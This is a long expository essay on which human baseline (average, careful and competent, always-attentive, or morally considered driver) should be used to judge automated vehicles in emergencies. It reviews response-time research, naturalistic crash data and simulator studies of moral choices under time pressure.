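# Choosing the Right Human Baseline When Judging AI Conduct in Emergencies

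## What a human baseline is and what it is used to decide

A human baseline is the human performance or judgement against which people compare an AI system's conduct. Developers use such baselines to test many kinds of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting how AI models perform on chemical and biological tests, asks developers who make such a comparison to state the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. The comparison is harder to set up for driverless cars because it usually concerns an unplanned emergency, and the human used for comparison was not there.

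Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 40 km/h on a street with a limit of 50. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead, and she needs 2.3 seconds to walk clear of the car's path. The car starts to brake 1.2 seconds after she appears and hits her at about 20 km/h. Would a human driver have done better?

At 40 km/h a car covers 11.1 metres every second, and under hard braking (7 metres per second squared) it needs another 8.8 metres to stop. A driver who was watching the road and braked after 0.8 seconds would have stopped about two metres short of her. A driver who was glancing at a phone and braked after 1.6 seconds would have hit her at about 35 km/h. A more cautious driver might have slowed to 25 km/h because of the parked van, and would have reached the spot after she had left it. Someone thinking it over at a desk might say that the car should have swerved into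 the empty oncoming lane and accepted some risk to its passengers. These numbers are only illustrative. The car did better than one of these people and worse than others, so whether it did better than a human depends on which of them is the baseline.

### Conflicts and responses

The car in the example runs on an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that do the whole driving task. That task includes watching the road, steering, braking and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The definition comes from the engineering body SAE, whose scale of driving automation runs from 0 to 5. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that the term covers levels 3 to 5, and that at levels 4 and 5 the system does not rely on a human who is ready to step in. Kusano, Beatty and their colleagues work for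 Waymo, which runs level 4 driverless taxis in several American cities.

The pedestrian and the car are in a conflict, a situation in which road users will collide unless at least one changes course or speed. *How Much Is Too Much?* (2025), a study of risk detection in everyday driving, uses almost the same definition. *AgenticConflictLens* (2026), which describes a system that searches long traffic videos for conflicts, traces the idea to work by Amundsen in 1977 and Hydén in 1987.

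Time to collision (TTC) measures how urgent a conflict is. UN Regulation 152 on emergency braking, as reproduced by the trade site MarkLines, defines it as the gap divided by the closing speed, which gives the time left if nobody changes speed or course. For the car in the example, TTC is 20 m divided by 11.1 m/s, or 1.8 seconds. TTC alone does not prove that there is a conflict. The cautious driver at 25 km/h has a TTC of 2.9 seconds but is in no conflict, because the pedestrian is out of the way after 2.3 seconds. *AgenticConflictLens* likewise does not accept TTC alone as proof, and checks it against the road users' paths and responses.

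Response time runs from the first evidence of a conflict to the start of braking or steering. That evidence can come after the other person is already in view. If the pedestrian had been standing on the kerb in plain sight for ten seconds, the clock would start only when she moved to step off.

The cautious driver is better at conflict avoidance, which means driving so that a conflict does not arise, for example by slowing near a school. The quick driver is better at collision avoidance, which means braking or steering once a conflict exists. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate contributions to safety and measures only collision avoidance. The study reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with a different driver in the car that had to respond.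 In 16 conflicts, Waymo's automated driving system prevented 12 collisions and a model of an attentive human prevented 10. These figures do not show how often either would have got into such a conflict.

### Which human?

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) observes that many people insist on a vehicle "at least as safe as a human driver", but that it is very difficult to say exactly what this means or how to measure it.

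The average-driver baseline represents the whole driving population, usually by its crash rate per mile. That population includes drunk, distracted and careless drivers, as the British government points out in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026).

The competent and careful driver is a legal standard that appears in UN vehicle rules and, as the "careful and competent" driver, in British law. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) defines a careful driver as one who obeys traffic law and anticipates hazards, and a competent driver as one with the skill and judgement to control the vehicle well. Competence requires more than avoiding crashes, and the paper gives the example of an automated driving system that parks across two bays in a busy car park without touching anything.

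One baseline is the expert or always-attentive driver, who never looks away from the danger. The best-known example is Waymo's model NIEON (for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict). Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that nobody drives like this, because everyone sometimes adjusts the controls or reaches for something.

Considered moral judgement is what people conclude is right when they have time and full information, or what ethical theories imply is right given that information. In the example, it is the judgement made at the desk. It provides a verdict on what should happen but no response time.

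People who agree on the general aim can still disagree about which of these baselines to use. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, consulted on three options for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. According to *Automated vehicles*, every respondent agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. They disagreed beyond that, and the Commissions left it to ministers to set the standard.

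### What people do and what they ought to do

A descriptive baseline records what people do, while a normative baseline sets out what they ought to do. The average driver is a descriptive baseline because it can be calculated from counts of crashes and miles driven. Considered moral judgement is normative, and so is the careful and competent driver, at least as the law uses the term. The *Statement of safety principles* section of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act (2024) aims at safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", a standard that applies regardless of how many drivers meet it.

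In practice, engineers and officials often mix the two. The draft British principles would require any human data used for comparison to be sufficiently representative of drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the rules. The data would therefore describe real people, but only those who meet a norm. NIEON similarly combines response times from records of real drivers with an assumption of unbroken attention. Kusano and colleagues defend this combination by arguing that reasonable driving means being attentive and unimpaired.

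A mixed baseline is acceptable, but anyone using one must defend both the accuracy of the data and the choice of these people as the standard for a machine. Data alone cannot justify that choice. Someone who takes the claim that an ADS is "better than a human" as purely factual has accepted the choice without hearing an argument for it.

Comparing an automated vehicle with human drivers at least provides a level of risk above zero that people already live with. The alternative is to require that the vehicle do no harm. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examines wording of this sort in the German rules on automated vehicles. Taken literally, it demands zero risk, which would rule out every automated vehicle, since some risk always remains.

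### One event or a whole fleet

A comparison of an ADS with humans can also cover either a fleet's total driving or a single event. According to Kusano and colleagues, ISO 34502, an international standard on scenario-based testing, allows both. A developer can set a ceiling on how often hazardous behaviour may occur, such as less than once in a given number of hours, or require the ADS to prevent any crash that a reference driver model, a computer model of a human driver, would have prevented in the same scenario.

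The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that over more than 220 million miles its vehicles were involved in 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. Suppose the car in the example belonged to that fleet. One more collision would hardly change the figure, but the pedestrian would still have a fair complaint if any attentive driver would have stopped. A car could also handle one emergency very well but belong to a fleet that gets into far too many of them.

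They also need very different amounts of evidence. Fatal crashes are rare, so it takes an enormous distance to show a difference in their rate. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation from German accident statistics that an ADS would have to drive 6.62 billion kilometres to show, at the 5% significance level, that it is about twice as good as human drivers on fatal accidents. Waymo's 220 million miles are roughly a twentieth of that. A stricter baseline increases the distance needed, because removing careless drivers from the human figures leaves fewer crashes to compare with.

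Reference models are appealing largely because a developer has hardly any miles before launch. Waymo's pre-launch testing draws on both approaches. It groups scenarios by the type of conflict and the other road user involved, and requires the automated driving system to do at least about as well as the NIEON reference model across each group. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require the system to outperform NIEON in every variation.

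### The four decisions a baseline serves

Regulators use a baseline to decide whether to approve a system. UN News (2026) reported in June that a new UN regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. The regulation is not yet in force. Countries have six months from the end of July to object, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). Regulators decide before a system is in general use, which limits the evidence they can use. The British government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft principles, partly because the collision record does not exist yet when the minister has to decide.

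After a crash, a human baseline is used to decide who or what was to blame. Wang and colleagues, drawing on work by Koopman and Widen, compare the ADS with a substitute driver. The ADS is to blame if it causes an accident that a careful and competent driver would not have caused in the same scenario. The comparison must be about that one event, so a fleet's good record does not excuse the ADS, just as thirty years of clean driving do not excuse someone who runs a red light. The British consultation suggests that the behaviours it lists for approval could also guide decisions about sanctions after a collision.

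Companies, officials and journalists use baselines to inform the public. Fleet-wide crash rates suit this purpose if the question is whether the technology makes roads safer, but people do not always think in rates. In workshops commissioned by the British transport department, participants tended to describe careful and competent driving as a set of behaviours. They accepted this benchmark more readily once it was clear that it was higher than the average driver's standard. Public argument can also depend on which human a speaker has in mind. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, Axios' *Robot vs. human* reported both the company's comparison with a fully attentive driver and safety researcher Philip Koopman's objection that a careful driver would have adjusted earlier.

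Finally, engineers use baselines to improve the design. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model that simulates when a careful and competent human would respond and which manoeuvre that person would choose. The company uses it to assess how well its ADS avoids crashes and to look for improvements. A baseline used this way does not have to settle anyone's duties, because engineers have something to investigate whenever the model stops in time and the ADS does not. They also need models of human drivers for the other cars in the simulation. Wang and colleagues want those models to include aggressive drivers and ordinary human error, which would make the simulated traffic realistic, though such models would be poor standards for the ADS.

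### Why reflexive responses matter to the choice

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), the research behind ReD, describes collision avoidance as "high-stakes, split-second decision making". A driver's response may be reflexive, meaning a fast, learned reaction made without weighing alternatives. (The term is broader than a physiological reflex, such as pulling a hand off a hot stove.) If most responses to sudden danger are reflexive, the candidate baselines look rather different than they would if people weighed their options.

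In that case, drivers would not be exercising considered moral judgement in the last second or two. Such judgement might still be a good standard for an ADS, whose designers have months to think about what the car should do, but its proponents would have to defend it as an ideal rather than as a description of what drivers do. A critic who says that "a human" would have made a better choice, and pictures a human who reflects, would be comparing the car with a driver who could not have been at the wheel.

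What counts as a competent and careful driver changes as well. If the final response is largely trained reaction, much of the care has to come earlier, when the driver chooses a speed and decides where to look. In the example, the driver who slowed for the parked van did not need quick reactions. A test that starts timing when the pedestrian appears would not measure that driver's earlier decision to slow down.

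Blame is harder to assign. It seems unfair to blame a driver for failing to compare options in 0.8 seconds if no human can do so. It is doubtful that the same excuse covers an ADS, because its developers decided much of its response before the car reached the street.

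## What drivers do in the last seconds before a crash

Much of the best evidence on emergency driving comes from cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars. The largest public collection is SHRP2 (the second Strategic Highway Research Program), an American naturalistic driving study that followed more than 3,000 drivers for up to a year and captured about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes. Simulators let researchers put many people through the same emergency, while police reports and the data recorders in crashed cars cover events that no camera filmed. Findings from these sources are fairly consistent on how a response unfolds but differ sharply on how many drivers respond at all.

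### From danger to movement

When a car brakes and the gap behind it closes, its image widens on the following driver's retina, which researchers call looming. A car of width w at distance d fills an angle of roughly w/d. If the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at roughly wv/d². Dividing this rate by the angle gives v/d, which is one divided by the time to collision (TTC). The driver can therefore see how urgent the situation is without knowing the other car's distance, speed or size.

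If a car is 30 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 3 metres per second, the time to collision (TTC) is 10 seconds and the car's image widens by 10% per second. At 15 metres and the same closing speed, the TTC is 5 seconds and the image widens by 20% per second. This widening is called looming. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, analysed recordings of rear-end crashes and near-crashes and found that 20% per second was roughly a threshold. Few drivers who were watching the road braked before looming reached that level, and most braked within a second of it. People in laboratory tests can detect looming several times weaker than this, so drivers in traffic seem to need more than barely detectable looming before they brake hard.

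Some drivers brake much later than others at the same level of looming, which a simple threshold does not explain. Markkula and colleagues prefer an account in which the brain accumulates evidence, with some random fluctuation, until it has enough to start a movement. Stronger looming adds evidence faster. Brake lights or a junction ahead can also add evidence for braking, while a turn signal on the car ahead can count against it. In several of the recordings where drivers braked very late, the car ahead had done something unexpected, such as signalling to leave a motorway and then stopping in its lane.

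*Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives expectation a larger role. In its theory, drivers constantly predict what other road users will do, and surprise accumulates, meaning evidence that violates those predictions. Brake lights ahead are surprising on an open motorway but expected at a red traffic light, where a driver who has already begun to slow down may not respond to them at all. This is why response time is measured from the first evidence of a conflict.

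One common mathematical measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that an observer gave to an event beforehand. With natural logarithms, an event with a probability of one half scores 0.7, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) applied this measure to recorded traffic, using probabilities from a computer model trained on real traffic. The paper tried the method on two events, a car that suddenly cut in and a car that stopped abruptly halfway through a right turn. These examples show that the calculation can be done, but two are too few to show that the scores match what drivers feel.

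Engström and colleagues then describe the build-up with an equation:

dA/dt = k·s(t) + λ·A(t) + noise

Here A is the accumulated evidence, s is the surprise at each moment, k sets how strongly surprise counts, and λ makes old evidence fade. The driver starts to brake or steer when A reaches a fixed level. If that level were low, the driver would react quickly but often brake needlessly. Raising it would reduce needless braking, but the driver would sometimes brake too late.

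In a simulation by Schumann and colleagues, a driver follows another car at 54 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds. The car ahead brakes hard. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this, because the car ahead at first appears to grow too slowly to notice, and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to react. Moving the foot from the accelerator to the brake takes 0.2 seconds more, so the car starts to slow after 1.4 seconds. Experimenters can time the foot movement in human drivers, but the split between the first two stages comes from the model. There is some reason to trust the model, because its total response times match human ones, including in an intersection emergency that Schumann and colleagues had not used to tune it.

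### Why no single response time fits

Crash investigators have long wanted one number for how quickly a driver should respond. In a well-known summary quoted in a report by the British laboratory TRL, the researcher Paul Olson wrote that 85 to 95% of drivers respond within about 1.5 seconds in a fairly straightforward situation, and that the minimum is about 0.75 seconds. In an influential 2000 review, Marc Green gave figures of about 0.7 seconds for events the driver fully expects, 1.25 for common signals such as brake lights, and 1.5 for complete surprises. Using figures like these means treating response time as a property of the driver.

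Markkula and colleagues started with 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses, mostly in the United States with some from Africa. In 142 of the events they could time, the driver had been looking away and looked back when the other vehicle was already looming above the threshold. All but one of these drivers braked within a second of looking back, after 0.42 seconds on average. In another 122 events, the driver was watching as the danger grew. Of these drivers, 20 braked before looming passed the threshold, 80 braked within a second after it did, and 22 took longer.

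Measuring reaction time from the first sight of strong looming would therefore make the distracted drivers seem very quick, but only because they looked up late, when the danger was already obvious. They also had less time left to respond.

Measuring reaction time from when the brake lights of the vehicle ahead come on does not help much either. In 59% of the events, the lights were on throughout the driver's last look at the road, and in 7% they never came on. In most of the rest, the driver braked more than a second after the lights came on, sometimes five or six seconds after, which is hard to call a reaction to the lights.

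Engström and colleagues replaced the single figure with a formula. They selected 36 rear-end events from SHRP2 in which the driver was unimpaired and looking ahead, and had people mark on the video when the first surprising evidence appeared and when it was clear that the gap was closing. The time between these points is the ramp-up time. The best-fitting line was:

response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

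The formula gives a response time of 0.63 seconds if the danger is obvious at once and 1.57 seconds if it takes two seconds to become clear. The driver in the earlier pedestrian example, who braked after 0.8 seconds, would be about average for a danger that took a third of a second to become clear. However, the formula is based only on rear-end events and may not apply to pedestrians.

The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was only 0.55, which means that ramp-up time accounts for about 30% of the variation in response time between events. Some of the rest will come from differences between drivers, and some from errors in judging from a video when a driver ought to have been surprised. Engström and colleagues also tried the formula on four simulator experiments whose average response times ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds. It explained 62% of the variation between those averages,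 but predicted an average of only 2.36 seconds for the slowest experiment.

The data also leave out drivers who noticed the danger early and braked gently, because they never produced a near-crash. Markkula and colleagues accept that this selection may bias the results somewhat. They argue that it could explain the lack of early responses, but not why responses cluster just after the threshold. They also used their findings to predict average response times in simulator experiments, where all drivers face the danger and stay in the data, and explained 73% of the variation. This is reassuring, but less so than it sounds, because Engström and colleagues used the same four experiments.

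Anyone who judges an automated driving system (ADS) against a fixed response time inherits the problem. With a fixed 1.25 seconds, an ADS that took 1.2 seconds to respond to a sudden and obvious danger would pass, although attentive people take about half as long. In a slowly developing conflict the same figure could fail an ADS for a delay that nearly every human driver would share. Engström and colleagues wrote their formula partly to avoid this, and it supplies the timing for Waymo's always-attentive driver model, NIEON. (The researchers work for Waymo, which has a stake in how quick the model is.)

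### Whether drivers brake or steer, and how hard

*Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes* (Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) examined what drivers did once they had noticed the danger. Reviewers watched video of 286 rear-end events (278 near-crashes and 8 crashes) and noted where the driver looked and whether there was a safe way out of the lane. The driver braked and stayed in the lane in 255 events, and braked and steered into another lane in the other 31. An escape path existed in 180 events, and in 132 the driver glanced around for one after noticing the danger.

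At least 149 drivers stayed in their lane even though they had room to leave it. Nearly all of the events ended without a crash, so staying was not necessarily a bad choice.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict whether each driver would only brake or also steer. It was right about 96% of the time. The most useful predictors were the time to collision (TTC) when the driver visibly reacted, the TTC when the danger first became visible, and whether there was an escape path.

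That 96% is probably too high. There were only 29 usable steering events, so the researchers copied them at random until they had 232, to balance the 249 braking events. They describe this as preparing the training data, but the published percentages fit a test on 145 events, which is 30% of the enlarged set and far more than 30% of the original. If the test events came from the enlarged set, copies of the same steering event could have been in both the training and the test data, and the program could have scored well by recognising them. Always predicting braking would have been right for 89% of the original events.

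Simulator experiments also show that the manoeuvre depends on the situation, which makes the general finding easier to believe than the percentage. McGehee, Mazzae and colleagues (2000), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake Systems Research Program Task 5, Part 1*, had 120 people drive in a simulator in Iowa for about ten minutes until another car pulled out at an intersection. All of them both braked and steered; 95 braked first, 20 steered first, and 5 did both at once. Steering was rare among the SHRP2 drivers, most likely because drivers are more inclined to go round a car crossing the road than a car in the same lane.

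*Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator study at the University of Leeds in which an oncoming car drifted into the participant's lane at one of three angles. The time left before a collision was the same in each case. When the car cut across steeply, most people steered behind it, towards the opposite lane. When it came only partly into their lane, they usually steered towards the shoulder. At the angle in between, where the car headed straight for them, most people crashed. Johnson and colleagues think this was because drivers could not tell whether the other car would keep coming or turn back, and neither side looked safe. People took about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to respond after the other car began to drift.

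A quicker response would not always have been better. When Schumann and colleagues removed the gradual build-up of evidence from their model, the simulated driver braked almost at once. When the oncoming car came only partly into the lane, this driver usually stopped in that car's path and could no longer steer around it. In the full model, the driver waited, which gave it time to see which side would be free.

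Braking force also varies. Markkula and colleagues found that the stronger the looming when drivers began to brake, the faster they increased the pressure. Earlier studies, using experiments and recordings of real traffic, had found that drivers often, but not always, brake close to the car's limit. Data recorders from real crashes suggest that many drivers stay well below it. *A Preliminary Characterisation of Driver Manoeuvres in Road Departure Crashes* (Riexinger and Gabler, 2018) used data from the recorders in cars that had run off the road. Steering was the most common evasive action, followed by braking, which averaged 0.41 g, or about 4 metres per second squared.

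How hard a driver brakes can change the result of a comparison with a machine. The attentive driver in the pedestrian example stopped two metres short on the assumption that they braked at 7 metres per second squared. At 0.41 g, with the same quick response, that driver would have hit the pedestrian at about 21 km/h, slightly faster than the automated car did. Cars leaving the road are a special case, and drivers may well brake harder for a pedestrian. But a baseline that combines a human response time with perfect braking describes a better driver than the response time alone suggests.

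### Drivers who appear to do nothing

Sarkar and colleagues cite an analysis of American police records in which drivers made no attempt to avoid 68% of crashes. If that is right, drivers typically don't respond to sudden danger, and much of the research on how people brake and steer concerns a minority of them.

Of the 323 recorded events that Markkula and colleagues kept for analysis, the driver braked in 309, steered without braking in 4 and did nothing in 10. All 10 events in which the driver did nothing ended in a crash. Even among the crashes, 90% of drivers braked.

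Part of the gap comes from how police records are made. An officer arrives after the crash and has to work out what the driver did from skid marks and what people say. Light or late braking may leave no mark. According to Sarkar and colleagues, researchers who used the same national database found that more than 60% of drivers' avoidance responses were coded "unknown". Suppose 60 out of 100 drivers have an unknown response and 68% of the other 40 did nothing. Then 27 drivers are known to have done nothing, but the true number could be anywhere from 27 to 87, a range that a percentage based only on the known cases doesn't show.

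The recordings are biased in the other direction. Markkula and colleagues left out 11 events in which the driver was still looking away at the moment of impact or closest approach, and 13 in which the driver's eyes had last been closed. These are the drivers one would expect not to respond. Exclusions of all kinds removed 17 of the original 116 crashes. If all 17 of those drivers did nothing, the total who did nothing would be 27 out of 116, or 23%, which is still about a third of the police figure.

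The two figures also cover different crashes. The 68% is for crashes of many types, while Markkula and colleagues looked only at rear-end events, some of them minor. A driver who falls asleep and leaves the road at night may have no chance to respond. The 286 events studied by Sarkar and colleagues cannot show how often drivers fail to respond, because every driver in the study braked or steered.

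Some drivers do fail to act. In the hardest version of a Canadian intersection experiment that Schumann and colleagues used to test their model, about a tenth of the participants crashed without any noticeable reaction. Schumann and colleagues suggest distraction as a possible cause. Markkula and colleagues similarly attribute much of the non-response in police data to glances away from the road that lasted until the collision. Most plausibly, drivers who see the danger in time nearly always do something, and most of those who do nothing never saw it. Drivers who never saw the danger should count in a baseline built from the whole driving population, but their crashes are weak evidence of how people respond to danger they have seen.

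### Are these responses reflexive?

Emergency braking is not a physiological reflex, which is a built-in link between a stimulus and a movement, such as blinking when something flies at the eye. Drivers have to learn which pedal to press, and the same brake lights can lead to hard braking on a motorway and no response at a red light. A driver may well flinch in an emergency, but the flinch does not determine which way they steer.

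Habit is a more plausible explanation. A habit is a learned response that a familiar cue triggers, whether or not it is the best response at the time. Drivers brake behind other cars every day and almost never swerve around them at speed, which would explain why so many of the SHRP2 drivers braked in lane when they had an escape route. But braking in lane was also sensible in most of those events, so the counts don't show whether drivers acted from habit or good judgement.

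Deliberate choice means comparing the likely outcomes of different actions and picking one. A driver who looks up to find a car looming ahead is unlikely to have time for this. The average reaction time of 0.42 seconds has to cover seeing the car, starting the movement and getting the foot to the brake.

Some researchers nevertheless model these manoeuvres as choices. *The application of the random regret minimization model to drivers’ choice* treats drivers in police-reported crashes as if they picked the action they expected to regret least. This model fitted the data slightly better (0.492) than a standard one in which drivers maximise their expected benefit (0.491 on the same measure of fit). But the study assumes regret and does not measure it. The two theories of choice fit almost equally well, which suggests that the crash records cannot show what drivers were thinking, or whether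 they made a choice at all.

The drivers' behaviour is a stronger objection to the word "reflexive". Many glanced around for a way out before or while they acted. In Leeds, people steered to different sides depending on the angle of the oncoming car. That looks like selection, even if it was fast. Schumann and colleagues build selection into their model, which generates a limited number of possible plans, scores them on factors such as collision risk, harsh braking and leaving the lane, and carries out the best one. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans cut its collision rate from 82% to 52% when the oncoming car headed straight at the driver. The full model, which considers fewer plans, was closer to human performance.

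The glances are only limited evidence that drivers weighed their options. At least 101 of the 132 drivers who looked for a way out ended up braking in lane. Some may have seen that the gap was too small and rejected it, which would be a real decision, though a very quick one. Others may have checked a mirror because they always do. The two cases look the same on video. The success of a model that scores plans also doesn't prove that drivers consciously compare them. Engström and colleagues say that a driver's "belief" in their theory is a set of probabilities and need not involve conscious thought.

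The data best fit a trained skill that adapts to the situation, something between habit and deliberate choice. "Reflexive" is a fair word for this if it means that drivers don't deliberately compare alternatives, but it is misleading if it suggests that they do the same thing in every emergency. A driver who looks up half a second before braking has no time to deliberate, but one who watches an oncoming car drift for four seconds might. None of these studies recorded what drivers were thinking, so the case against deliberation rests mainly on timing and is weaker when drivers had more time.

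A response made without deliberation can still tell us something about the person. We credit a goalkeeper with saving a close shot, for example, even though she has no time to think about it. The philosopher Peter Railton has argued that people acting fluently can respond to good reasons without stopping to consider them. Part of his argument is that deliberation is itself something people do, so if every reasonable act needed deliberation beforehand, deliberating would need it too, and nobody could ever begin. At some point people have to rely on competence they have already acquired.

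On this view, what a person has learned to notice and avoid can reflect what they care about. A driver who steers into a gap without thinking may be showing years of care in keeping track of the cars alongside. By the same reasoning, we could criticise a driver whose first response to any obstacle is to swerve without knowing what is alongside.

The argument is most convincing for situations drivers have practised. Most have braked behind another car thousands of times, but very few have had to avoid one coming straight at them. When people crash in an unfamiliar situation like that, the likelier explanation is that they lacked the skill to avoid it, and it would be rash to infer their values from the direction they steered.

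## Whether drivers make moral choices under time pressure

Recordings of real emergencies show which way a driver steered, but the driver rarely had to choose between harming one group of people and another. Some researchers therefore stage that choice in a driving simulator or virtual reality. The driver has to hit something, and the options differ in how many people would be hurt or who they are. The idea comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

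Researchers usually call the option that does the least harm "utilitarian", after the theory that judges actions by their total consequences. "Harm-minimising" is a safer term for what drivers do, because a driver can hit the smaller group without holding any moral theory or noticing that there were two groups.

### Surprise crashes with about two seconds to act

In *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?*, Pradhan, Jeong and Ross (2019) had 16 people drive an uneventful simulated route for at least ten minutes. A school bus then approached in the opposite lane, and a truck close behind it pulled out into the driver's path. Barriers or barrels blocked the right side of the road. The brakes were programmed to fail at that moment, so the driver could only steer left into the bus, steer right into the barriers, or hit the truck head-on.

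Of the 16 drivers, nine steered left, three steered right and four did not steer. The seven who did not steer left (43.75%) avoided the bus. Afterwards, all 16 watched a video of the situation and, with no time pressure, picked the response they thought most ethical. Eleven (68.75%) picked one that avoided the bus.

The same people drove and answered, so differences between groups cannot explain the gap. But only eight drivers did one thing and recommended the other. Six hit the bus and later chose to spare it, and two did the reverse. A gap that size could easily be chance (p = 0.29), and Pradhan and colleagues accept that the sample was probably too small.

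The scoring of the answers is also doubtful. Four of the 11 people counted as having "spared the bus" in the interview had said only that they would brake, although the simulator had made braking useless. At the wheel, 14 of the 16 had pressed the brake pedal, so some of them may have tried to do what they later recommended.

None of the drivers described the event as an ethical choice. Pradhan and colleagues are not sure the drivers even noticed the school bus, since a truck was coming straight at them, and a driver who never noticed the bus did not decide to hit it. Six drivers said they wished they had responded differently. Most of them wished they had driven more slowly or paid more attention, so their regrets were mostly about failing to avoid the conflict, not about whom they had hit.

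Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making Behind the Wheel*, gave 32 drivers in a simulator up to two seconds to avoid hitting five pedestrians. For some drivers the alternative was to hit one pedestrian, and for others it was an empty path. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, reports that 43% of the drivers whose alternative was to hit one pedestrian made the harm-minimising choice. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* (Wang, Miller and Zhang, 2025), a later simulator study, reports that the other 57% did not act.

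The case with an empty path is more revealing, because only 62.5% of drivers avoided the five pedestrians even though they could have done so without hitting anyone. No serious moral view recommends hitting five people instead of steering onto an empty path, so the other drivers must have failed to see the way out or failed to steer in time. Eye tracking supports this, because drivers under time pressure were less likely to glance at the two sides of the crossing.

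If more than a third of drivers fail when they face no moral trade-off, the 57% figure is weak evidence of anyone's moral preferences. The results of the two versions of the experiment also differed by only about three drivers, assuming the groups were the same size.

### Four seconds, and then one

People do much better with a little more time and a simpler task. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 189 people wearing virtual-reality headsets sat in a car moving at a constant 36 km/h. Figures appeared out of fog in both lanes, and participants had four seconds to choose a lane with the arrow keys. When one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six in the other, between 7 and 12 of the 189 hit the larger group. In another part, most people drove into a chasm when that would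 save five or more others. A few said afterwards that they had driven into the group because the car seemed too slow to kill anyone, which is a kind of moral calculation that the experiment wasn't designed to measure.

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, varied the time. Their 105 participants chose between pairs of obstacles, including objects, animals and people, with either four seconds or one second to respond. The researchers then fitted a model that gives each obstacle a single value. Leaving aside small adjustments for lane, the chance of saving obstacle A and hitting obstacle B is:

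P(save A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

With four seconds, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, a difference of 0.64 that gives the boy about a 65% chance of being saved. Obstacles of equal value would each have a 50% chance, and a large difference makes the choice nearly certain.

This model predicted 91.6% of choices in the four-second trials but only 80.8% in the one-second trials, where the range of values also shrank by half. Participants' choices were less consistent in the one-second trials. They may have had too little time to work out what they cared about, or they may have pressed the wrong key.

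In some trials one lane was empty, so hitting the only obstacle was almost certainly a mistake. Participants hit it in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds to choose and 12.0% when they had one. If people make mistakes at these rates in all trials, even a perfect model of their preferences could predict no more than about 97% of the slow choices and 88% of the fast ones. Mistakes alone could therefore explain about nine points of the eleven-point fall. Sütfeld and colleagues acknowledge that errors might explain the whole effect.

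People in a hurry made mistakes both by changing lanes and by staying in their lane, so the mistakes were not just failures to move in time. Such failures would have left more people in their starting lane, but a preference for staying there appeared only in the four-second trials.

Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that algorithms can be preferable to humans under high time pressure. Their results support this conclusion with respect to consistency, but do not establish which choices an algorithm should consistently make.

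The Osnabrück group, which ran both of these experiments, later compared different ways of presenting a dilemma. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) gave 85 people the same kind of dilemma either as text or as a realistic scene, and either on an ordinary screen with unlimited time or in a headset with about four seconds to respond. Choices were much the same in every condition. In a second study with 93 people, a limit of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds weakened the usual preference for saving the young over the old. The researchers again could not tell whether people had valued the victims differently or had misread their ages and pressed the wrong key.

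About four seconds therefore seems to be enough for people to choose between two visible options by pressing one key, when they expect the choice. Applying that figure to drivers on the road would be a mistake, because these participants knew that a dilemma was coming, whereas the drivers who met the school bus had practised in the simulator but had no warning of the crash.

### Why more time did not steadily change the choices

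Wang and colleagues tried to vary how much time participants had to respond while using a steering wheel. Their 31 participants were undergraduates, 25 of them women, who either had a driving licence or were eligible for one. The simulated car travelled at a steady 35 mph, and neither the brake nor the accelerator worked. A bus and a truck, one behind the other, came into view in the left lane 4, 5 or 7 seconds ahead of the car. The rear vehicle then pulled out into the participant's lane.

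The researchers counted a choice as harm-minimising if it spared the bus, for example by hitting the truck or running off the road. On average, 44% of choices met this standard when the vehicles were visible 4 seconds ahead, 74% at 5 seconds and 61% at 7 seconds. The fall between 5 and 7 seconds is not what we would expect if extra time simply allowed better moral reasoning.

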